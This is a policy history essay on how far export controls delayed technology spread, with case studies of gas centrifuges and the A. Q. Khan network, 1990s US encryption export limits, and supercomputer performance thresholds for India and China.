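The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons replaced case-by-case refusals with general rules. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities. Suppliers promised not to export specialised nuclear equipment unless such inspections applied to it. The Zangger Committee, an informal group of exporting countries that first met in 1971, listed the equipment this promise covered. After India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, suppliers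 formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment technology.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme and had bought centrifuge components from Western companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not met since 1978, became active again and tightened its rules, which now cover dual-use industrial equipment as well as specialised nuclear goods. Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required every state to have export controls. Acton judges that these efforts, together with better national controls, "almost certainly" helped to slow the secret programmes that came to light later, but he does not estimate by how much. He also reports that about 110 states can now make goods on the dual-use list, more than twice the group's membership.

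Suppliers can also sell centrifuges without giving away the know-how. Urenco, a consortium formed from the British, Dutch and German programmes of the 1960s, supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France. It does so under a "black box" arrangement, so the operators never learn the classified details of the design.

The United States led the push for secrecy and now uses European centrifuges, but a backfire from secrecy is a weak explanation for its decline. In 1960 General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop centrifuges openly, and Hartman warned that classification could hold back the technology. But the Europeans also classified their work and still built the leading design. A likelier explanation is that the United States already had large diffusion plants and kept running them. Wood, Glaser and Kemp noted in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*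 that one of the last two diffusion plants in the world was American.

### The theft from Urenco and the Khan network

In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco in the Netherlands, hardly 15 years after the four governments had agreed to keep the technology secret. Pakistan still needed equipment, so Khan and his associates bought dual-use goods abroad through secret networks. Within a few years Pakistan had a hidden enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies tried only half-heartedly to stop or slow the programme because they put Cold War aims first.

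According to the 1964 study, a country like Pakistan lacked foreign knowledge and imported equipment, and the theft made up for most of that. Secrecy had limited how many people knew how to build a modern centrifuge, but one insider was enough to breach it.

From the 1980s A. Q. Khan's organisation passed centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. This was a new problem for a system that relied on agreement among the advanced suppliers, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not refuse a sale by Pakistan. Braun and Chyba describe "rings" in which countries outside the established group of suppliers exchanged weapons technology and supported one another's programmes.

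American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by 2000. They followed parts from the factory, and in 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that year.

### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp's article examines whether controls on centrifuges could have worked even without A. Q. Khan. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp puts the sample at 21 programmes and says that he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. They also studied what a country needs to build a centrifuge.

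Kemp concludes that today's policies would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes in his sample. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his article, 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, at a level that many or most developing countries could arguably reach today. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who largely agrees with Kemp, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

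Kemp's explanation is that the basic machine has stayed the same since the 1960s while ordinary industry has improved. The necessary engineering and manufacturing tools were state of the art when the United States designed its controls in the 1950s, but they had become common by the 1970s and 1980s, when Kemp says the technological barrier ended. He believes that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could cover. Running a research and development programme remains difficult.

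Kemp would keep the controls. They make a country do the work itself and spend time on faults that an experienced supplier would know how to fix. They also limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb. But he thinks governments rely too much on controls and neglect the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

The sample makes the task look easier than it is because it includes only countries that decided to work on centrifuges and leaves out any government that considered the obstacles and never started. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds a similar bias in studies of economic and political sanctions. He argues that sanctions work but that most of their success is hidden, as are the export orders that buyers never place.

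An enrichment plant also requires connecting large numbers of centrifuges and running them together. In its 1960 study, Union Carbide expected this to take a significant part of the time needed to build one. Its own small team soon managed it, but few countries had engineers with that team's experience.

Other researchers argue that countries need outside help. Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), a report of a discussion with the researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, opens with the claim that those who seek nuclear weapons rarely develop programmes on their own. The conference presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* names Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as states that could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign purchases.

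Much of this disagreement is about which countries to count. Kemp's sample includes states such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges independently and never built a bomb. The others look at states that wanted weapons and were short of engineers. Export controls exist mainly to stop this second group, so Sweden's success doesn't tell us much about whether controls work. But Pakistan and Iran may have sought foreign help because it looked quicker, not because they needed it.

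### What the stolen design cost its users

Pakistan had begun work on a simpler centrifuge of its own before it switched to plans that A. Q. Khan had stolen. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the switch slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the reasons for the designers' choices. Soviet engineers lacked the same kind of tacit knowledge when they copied Western chips. Because the new machine was harder to build, Pakistan also had to change the rest of its enrichment plans.

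Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan, working from stolen plans, took six years to complete its centrifuge design. Home-grown programmes that used the simpler kind of machine took two years on average. On these figures, the stolen plans delayed Pakistan by about four years.

The estimated four-year delay assumes that Pakistan could have matched the average, but many of the countries in that average probably had stronger industries. If the American analysts of 1964 were right that a country like Pakistan could not develop centrifuges alone, the theft made the programme possible rather than delaying it. The six and two years also measure the time needed to complete a design, not to produce material for a bomb. Even if the four-year delay was real, it resulted from Pakistan's own choice of design. Controls contributed by making parts harder to buy, but nobody has separated that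 effect from the rest.

Iran inherited the same weak design. Its engineers recognised that the machine was poor, but they could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, about two decades after the network's first deliveries. Scholars disagree about whether the deliveries helped. Burr cites the historian Feroz Khan, who thinks they gave Iran a head start, and Kemp, who thinks Iran would have done better with the simpler type of machine that Zippe had worked on. Neither view includes an estimate in years.

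North Korea made better choices, picking a superior Pakistani model and moving quickly to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so A. Q. Khan's network did not bring that test forward. The network may have enlarged North Korea's arsenal since then.

Montgomery even calls the spread of centrifuges a nonproliferation success. The borrowed technology was hard to use, and because all the recipients used similar parts, intelligence agencies could more easily recognise what the recipients were buying. Knowledge of the design later helped outsiders sabotage Iran's plant, including with the computer virus Stuxnet. Montgomery's conclusion fits Libya well and Iran to some extent, but it goes too far for Pakistan, which did get its bomb, with A. Q. Khan's organisation playing a central part in enriching the uranium.

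Kroenig reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about foreign help in general. In *Exporting the Bomb* he argued that transfers of sensitive technology speed the spread of nuclear weapons, and he identified at least fourteen between 1958 and 2002, covering enrichment, plutonium separation and weapon designs. Montgomery replies that the recipients had limited success.

Statistical comparisons cannot easily show how much outside help contributes to a bomb program. The states that ask for help are often the ones least able to use it, so a simple comparison with unaided states makes help look less effective than it is. But suppliers may prefer customers who are determined to build a bomb, which would make help look more effective than it is. Researchers have had similar disputes about civilian assistance. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 article "Spreading Temptation" linked peaceful nuclear cooperation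 agreements to the spread of weapons, and Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published responses to it in *Correspondence* (2010).

### Badly run programmes suffer most

Libya had parts and plans but not the people to use them. A. Q. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and technical know-how. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as programmes held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and he accepts that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Refusing to sell a part may stop a badly run programme for years, while a well-run one can make the part itself.

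The governments that most want a bomb are often bad at building one. Montgomery notes that regimes centred on one ruler, apart from military ones, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often and to succeed less often. Iraq's wider programme suffered from poor choices as well as obstacles. In the 1980s it favoured an electromagnetic method of enrichment that an Oak Ridge study had dismissed in 1961 as too inefficient for weapons production. It's unclear how far the controls pushed Iraq towards that method.

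Controls might also backfire by pushing a country to make everything at home, where outsiders have less to watch. Imports leave traces, which intelligence agencies used against Libya. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, argues that studies of policies against nuclear proliferation too often ask only whether a policy succeeded, and so overlook dangerous reactions to it. The closest example is North Korea's move to domestic production. Even so, an earlier foreign order for aluminium tubes had revealed its programme, and Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled that intelligence better. Montgomery also suggests that selling some equipment might give suppliers more influence than refusing, because a customer who depends on imports has less reason to learn to make the goods.

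### Why so few countries built the bomb

In 2016, Acton counted fourteen states operating enrichment plants, and many more have the industry to build one. Only nine have nuclear weapons. Montgomery cites the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who observed that the gap between the number of states able to build a bomb and the number that have one keeps growing.

Controls cannot explain why a country that already has the technology does not build nuclear weapons. Italy, Sweden, Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands all worked on centrifuges. Montgomery argues that Sweden, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and others ended their weapons efforts early because they lacked a motive, though he concedes that motive is hard to study. Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further but also had no clear reason to continue.

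Kemp thinks most capable states are satisfied with knowing that they could build a bomb if they ever had to. Building one would put at risk their strong economic and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, above all the United States. He also gives weight to the norm against nuclear weapons, which nearly all states have accepted by signing the treaty. Jenkins suggests that treaty members see a shared benefit in avoiding a nuclear arms race with their neighbours. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining.

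Inspections complicate this account because they are separate from both export controls and motives. A government that expects inspectors to catch it building weapons has less reason to try. Acton thinks it difficult to deny that inspections helped keep the spread of weapons much slower than that of nuclear technology. Export controls gave governments a reason to accept inspections, because access to legal trade depends on it.

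Controls therefore have a limited role. Alliances, norms and a lack of need better explain why most countries that could have built a bomb did not. Controls matter for the few countries that wanted the bomb and had trouble making the equipment, such as Libya, Iraq and Iran, which were also the countries that governments worried about most. A delay can be decisive in such cases, because leaders change their minds about nuclear programmes, and other governments can use the time to threaten them or strike a deal. Libya, for example, gave up its programme before it had a working plant.

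Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, so export controls had not kept it from enriching on a large scale. In 2015 it agreed to limit the number and type of its machines, mostly for ten to fifteen years, in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement also required it to seek approval before importing certain dual-use goods. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched far beyond the deal's limits. When Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran had still not tested a weapon, more than three decades after A. Q. Khan's network began to supply it. Poor designs, export controls, sabotage, diplomacy and Iran's hesitation all contributed to the delay, and there is no reliable way to tell how much of it the controls caused.

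## Encryption software in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, just as American companies were building it into web browsers and office programs for customers worldwide. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It is harder to control than centrifuge parts bought abroad, which officials can stop at the border, because anyone can copy the software and send it down a telephone line.

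### Why the law treated software as a weapon

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and strong encryption makes them unreadable. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that after the Second World War almost all customers for cryptographic equipment were governments and armed forces. The United States therefore put all such equipment, whatever its use, on the munitions list along with fighter aircraft.

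The munitions rules suited sales of cipher machines to governments, but not software sales. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the customer, and a company that sells through resellers often doesn't know who its customers are. The department relied heavily on the NSA's advice. It could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national interest, with no possibility of court review and no duty to consider whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. Officials made exceptions, above all for banks, which could use encryption of any strength to protect money transfers.

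The US government lost its near-monopoly on cryptography in the 1970s. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which grew out of work at IBM, for its own sensitive but unclassified data. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to restrain this research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break the export laws, but the talk went ahead. The agency also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily submit their papers for review.

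The government had more success with products. The National Research Council committee, which interviewed senior intelligence officials, found that the export rules were meant partly to delay the spread of strong encryption, which the officials accepted they could not prevent for ever. The rules also let the government monitor and influence what companies made, because companies had to show it their products before exporting them.

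### What a 40-bit key is worth

If a cipher has no flaws, an eavesdropper without the key has to try possible keys until one works. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2 to the power of 40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, and on average it finds the right one in half that time.

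| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | About 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10 to the power of 38 | About 10 to the power of 22 years |

Faster machines make little difference against a 128-bit key. A million of these machines working together would still need about 10¹⁶ years to break one, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

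Computers of the 1990s were much slower than the machine in this example, but they could break 40-bit keys. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the 40-bit encryption on a message to Netscape's online order form in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same, also in eight days, with one $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second.

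The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits got quick approval for export. The National Research Council committee looked for an analytical basis for the number 40, found none, and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise.

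An attacker breaks a public key by solving a mathematical problem, such as finding the factors of a large number, so a public key has to be much longer than an ordinary key to give the same protection. Export rules also capped public keys at 512 bits.

The NSA had reason to worry about how many people used encryption, even when it could break the cipher. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. While few people encrypt, the equipment can pick out a message as interesting because it is encrypted. If even a few percent of the world's traffic used 40-bit keys, the equipment could not sort it and would fill its disks with worthless messages.

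### PGP, a textbook and the Bernstein case

The number of users also mattered in the government's investigation of Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He intended people to pass it around on diskettes and warned them not to use it outside the United States. Someone else posted it to an internet newsgroup, where people abroad could copy it. By 1993 he was under criminal investigation for possible violations of the export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges. The National Research Council committee reasoned that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might.

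Diffie and Landau suspect that publishing PGP's source code as a book helped end the investigation. MIT Press printed the code in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government never challenged the implied claim that the First Amendment protected a book even if a computer could read it.

The government took a similar position on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. When an engineer named Philip Karn asked for a ruling, officials let him export the book, which included printed source code, but not a diskette with the same code. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code themselves. The committee saw some logic in the ruling, because typing in the code gives an adversary another chance to make mistakes, and controls usually rely on many small obstacles. But it concluded that the export rules looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an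 extreme.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had developed an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, distribute a program that used it and discuss both at public meetings. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. Bernstein won in her court and then in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit.

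These victories set less legal precedent than their fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then rewrote its rules and persuaded the court that the case was moot, so the rehearing never took place. Another federal court had already dismissed Karn's suit over the diskette. The Supreme Court never ruled on the controls on source code, although Diffie and Landau think the government saw a real danger that the Court would strike them down.

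### Key escrow and the end of the key-length limits

In 1993 the government proposed replacing DES with Clipper, a system with a stronger, 80-bit cipher and a built-in way for officials to read messages. Federal agencies would hold separate parts of a copy of each key, an arrangement called key escrow. The government adopted the standard, but few used it.

The administration then used export rules to promote the same idea. Under a notice in the Federal Register (1996), companies could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they committed to building or marketing products with key recovery, a newer term for much the same thing, used because "key escrow" had acquired a bad name. As the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains, the law put no limits on the encryption Americans could use at home. Most companies did not want to pay for two versions of the same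 product, so the administration was trying to influence the home market through export rules.

This strategy damaged trust in American products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes a 1998 report in which advisers to the Commerce Department said that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that every American encryption product had a back door. The advisers blamed this partly on the key recovery rules. Encryption at the 56-bit limit was also becoming easier to break. Tech Monitor reported that in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, cracked a DES message in 56 hours with purpose-built hardware. That September the government made 56-bit products easier to export, but by then customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits.

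Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the government's final retreat. The internet created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies had little reason to put strong security into products they could not export. The intelligence agencies had also lost some of their enthusiasm. Officials had publicly justified the controls as a way to catch terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to serve court-ordered police surveillance more than bulk interception.

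The United States had also hoped that its allies would adopt similar limits. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from controls, which implied that they would control stronger ones. But in 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting commercial communications, and European governments concluded that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from American eavesdropping.

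A bill in Congress to loosen the controls had passed five House committees by September 1999, when Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor in export decisions. Companies could export retail products almost freely after a single government review, which officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. That summer the European Union ended controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners, and the United States lifted its licence requirement for the same countries.

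The government kept some of its controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Products that protect large communications networks, the NSA's main targets, did not qualify as retail. When a senator called for new encryption controls after the attacks of September 11, 2001, neither the Bush administration nor the rest of Congress joined him.

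### How much foreigners could buy elsewhere

Companies argued throughout the decade that the controls were pointless because foreigners already made good encryption. Their main evidence was a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, which had found 1,181 products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. The National Research Council committee examined the brochures and manuals of some of the foreign products and found that many had obvious weaknesses. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and another recommended one master key for a whole organisation. The committee thought that American products of the same kind were no better on average. Trusted Information Systems had obtained physical copies of fewer than 10 percent of the more than 800 products whose brochures it held.

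The committee put more weight on the difference between programs that only encrypt and general-purpose programs, such as word processors, with encryption built in. Foreign companies sold many encryption-only programs, but a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. People use encryption far more often when it comes with a program they already have, so a long list of foreign encryption-only programs did not mean that many foreigners used encryption.

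Hoffman and colleagues updated the survey of foreign encryption products in the spring of 1999. They asked for information on internet mailing lists and searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides. In three weeks they raised the total to 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain led with 139 products, followed by Germany with 104. In all, 512 foreign companies made or distributed the products. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES, and the researchers judged foreign and American products to be comparable in average quality.

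The survey shows that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption by 1999, but it counted products, not sales. Some of the growth in products since the previous survey may reflect better searching. For instance, five of Mexico's six products came from a company founded in 1996, so some of them may have existed when that survey was done. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

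Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is a stronger example of backfire. German banks wanted better encryption for their online customers than the exported versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers provided, and Brokat sold it to them. By 1998 the company had half of the European internet banking market and had opened an American office. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue, because Brokat used its encryption sales to sell banks other software. Other foreign companies advertised that they were free of American rules. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and no back doors.

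Nobody could reliably estimate the total loss. The National Research Council committee found plausible estimates of the affected market ranging from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Much of the uncertainty came from programs with built-in encryption. If a foreign customer rejected an office program because its encryption was weak, the loss could be counted as the program's full price or only the small part attributable to encryption. Brokat seems to have been an exception, since American companies still dominated the world software market, but the committee worried that they would struggle to win back any market they lost.

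### FREAK and Logjam

Weak encryption remained in use long after the rules changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher that both support. Programmers had included weak "export" ciphers to satisfy the American rules, and many servers still accepted them fifteen years after the government dropped the limits. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) calls these ciphers "weak by design".

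In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could, with some browsers, make the two sides use a 512-bit export key even though both supported much stronger ones. The attacker could then break the short key and read or change the traffic. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian 2016) reports that breaking a server's export key cost about $100 by then. Because the attacker could force the use of the weak key, a limit meant for foreigners could endanger even an American visiting an American website.

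On the day of the disclosure, 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the export keys. The share fell to 6.5 percent within a week and to 1.8 percent by March 2016. An attack also required a vulnerable browser. Of 1.2 million page loads on the researchers' test site, 18 percent came from vulnerable browsers, although the visitors were not a representative sample.

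Later in 2015 Adrian, Halderman and colleagues disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, whereas FREAK depended on faults in particular browsers. Their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 percent relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of computing on that number in advance, an attacker could break an individual connection in about a minute. The makers of the major browsers responded by rejecting short keys.

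These percentages measure how many sites were open to attack, not how many people were harmed. The export rules were only part of the cause, since website operators and software makers had had fifteen years to remove the old ciphers. Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that his team had not expected to find any servers that still supported them.

### What the agencies gained

The controls achieved their first aim, delay, better than their reputation suggests. Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography, and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Both opposed the controls, so they had no motive to flatter the policy, although critics who blame the controls for poor security have some reason to stress their power. The National Research Council committee, which wanted looser rules, agreed that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption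 worldwide. The FBI told the committee that the controls had quite possibly held back sales of encryption products even inside the United States, where the law did not restrict encryption. Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* also judges that the controls probably slowed the spread of encryption there.

The controls affected Americans because software companies typically made about half their sales or more abroad and preferred to make one version of each product. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in shops in the United States and Canada, but far more Americans used the version that anyone could download, which had 40-bit encryption. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that buyers could replace, though the committee expected that many would not. Most websites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all its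 encryption code to avoid trouble with the export rules.

Netscape's domestic and export versions offer rare evidence of what would have happened without the control. By early 1996 the company was selling 128-bit encryption in the United States, but the general limits on foreign sales lasted until January 2000, so ordinary foreign customers waited about four years for the stronger version. Some waited less because Brokat and other companies sold software that strengthened the exported browsers.

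The evidence for a wider delay is weaker. Few people used encryption in the United States either, and the committee could not tell how much of this was due to the controls and how much to a lack of interest in security. The United States is a poor comparison for the rest of the world because the controls also weakened products there. Diffie and Landau themselves list other obstacles, including heavy initial spending and little benefit until nearly everyone used encryption. In August 2000, months after the limits had gone, they still described the protected share of the world's communications as minuscule. The forty years of success also include decades in which hardly any businesses wanted encryption, so the controls had little demand to hold back.

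The controls also did not affect the most important intelligence targets. Major powers made their own ciphers, some of which the United States could not in practice break. The controls helped the agencies mainly by keeping other people's traffic readable. How much useful intelligence this produced is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the lost sales and weaker security. The agencies also learned about American products through licensing, which required companies to explain their products in detail and sometimes hand over source code. The committee warned that the government would learn much less about encryption products if foreign companies took over the market.

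*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) concludes that attempts to deny access to technology that is almost entirely software are likely to fail, a judgement that would also apply to AI model weights. PGP supports this view, since the government could not recall it once it was online. Netscape and Microsoft are a partial exception, because the government could control what they shipped without controlling the underlying knowledge. They were large companies that the government could easily find, and breaking the export laws would have hurt them badly. Open-source software was written and shared by loose groups of programmers around the world, with no such company for the government to regulate. If an American open-source program left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves.

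## Supercomputers in India and China

Few products have been easier for governments to control than the supercomputers of the 1980s. Each weighed tonnes, cost tens of millions of dollars and came from one of a few companies in the United States and Japan, which knew where their machines were. An encryption program, by contrast, could be sent abroad over a telephone line. Supercomputers became harder to control during the 1990s, because ordinary computers became powerful enough to do much of the same work.

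### Why governments controlled supercomputers

Supercomputers are the most powerful computers of their day. Weapon designers use them to simulate nuclear explosions, intelligence agencies to break codes, and engineers to calculate how air flows round an aircraft or missile. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study commissioned by the US government, that controls on these machines make sense only under three conditions. Some important military problem must require a very powerful computer, a hostile country must be capable of working on that problem, and it must be possible to track the machines. They thought all three held during the Cold War.

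Computing power matters less for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later ones. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. Realistic simulation also requires data from nuclear tests, which few countries have. The US Department of Energy, in a study summarised by GAO in 1998, therefore expected powerful computers to help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned all tests. A country making its first, simple weapons could manage with personal computers.

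In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main suppliers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. For the first seven years officials worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. They could refuse a sale or attach safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance, checks of the computer's logs and limits on who could use it. Soviet collectors obtained chipmaking equipment in bulk, but Goodman and colleagues found few cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer during the Cold War, and judged the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations".

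### Thresholds that ordinary computers overtook

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold, which classed any computer above 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) as a supercomputer. Mtops measures how fast a computer would run if all its hardware worked at full speed, which real programs rarely achieve. For scientific calculations, one Mtops is roughly a million arithmetic operations a second.

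| Year | Where the special controls began |
|---|---|
| 1984 | A list of about ten machines, and new ones above roughly 100 Mtops |
| 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| 1996 | For China and Russia, 2,000 Mtops for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 2002 | For the same countries, 190,000 Mtops |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years because processors improved quickly. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because her company made desktop workstations that exceeded it.

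Goodman and colleagues proposed a method for setting the number. They looked for a lower limit, below which a government could no longer keep computers from a determined buyer at a reasonable cost. A computer is hard to track if it is small and cheap, if dealers sell thousands of them, if companies resell them after a few years, or if owners can upgrade them without the maker's help. In 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics sold a server with two processors for $128,000 and the same model with eighteen for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the small version legally and add processors later.

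They put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. They also looked for an upper limit, the performance of the least powerful computer that could run an important military program. Many such programs needed about 7,000 or 10,000 Mtops, so a threshold between the two limits could still be useful.

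The method also shows how long such a control can last. Suppose a weapons program needs a computer of at least 6,000 Mtops. In 1995 a threshold of 5,000 Mtops could keep one from a hostile country. By 1997 the country could buy one through ordinary dealers, so the control would have delayed the program by about two years.

Clusters made the limit harder to define. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share one job over a network, and officials can't easily control any of its parts. For many programs, about sixteen linked workstations could match a machine with more closely connected processors. Clusters did badly at jobs such as weather forecasting, in which processors constantly need one another's results, because networks were slow at the time. Goodman and colleagues therefore based their lower limit on single machines and warned that clusters needed further study.

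The Clinton administration relied on their work when it raised the thresholds in January 1996. Export licences for powerful computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. By September 1997 American companies had sent 77 such machines to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Exporters had also illegally shipped 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of the export laws and paid an $8.5 million fine.

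GAO criticised the evidence behind the change. It found that Goodman and colleagues had not shown that the machines were uncontrollable or calculated what tracking them would cost. Companies' estimates of how many machines would be too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues were also supposed to assess what China or Russia could do with powerful computers, but did not because the government had not collected the data. American officials could not explain why they had chosen a threshold of 2,000 Mtops for military buyers when the study put the limit of control at more than twice that level.

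The auditors also found little foreign competition. American companies dominated sales abroad, the few Japanese and European makers faced similar controls at home, and China, India and Russia built small numbers of lower-quality machines. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept. It argued that American computers had become too common to track, a problem even if no foreign company made comparable ones.

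The auditors were right that the evidence was thin, but Goodman and colleagues had described a real trend. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so many exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China. A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had found the controls still workable, "although much weaker than in the past".

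Michael Hayden, who became director of the NSA in 1999, wrote in 2015 that he had also argued against the limits. He still wanted a lead in computing power, but thought the limits were weakening the American industry the agency relied on. His remarks appear in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*.

### India's Cray and the PARAM machines

In the late 1980s India bought a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, for weather forecasting. The United States had agreed to sell only a less powerful model than India wanted. According to Goodman and colleagues, the safeguards also kept India's scientists from using the machine. They say India decided to build its own computers because of these restrictions and the high price of foreign ones.

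In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a parallel computer, which divides a problem among many processors. In 1991 the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000, which used transputers, processors that the British company Inmos had designed to be linked together. The PARAM 8600 followed in 1992 and added Intel's i860 processor. India had no factory that could make such chips, but its engineers could buy them on the open market.

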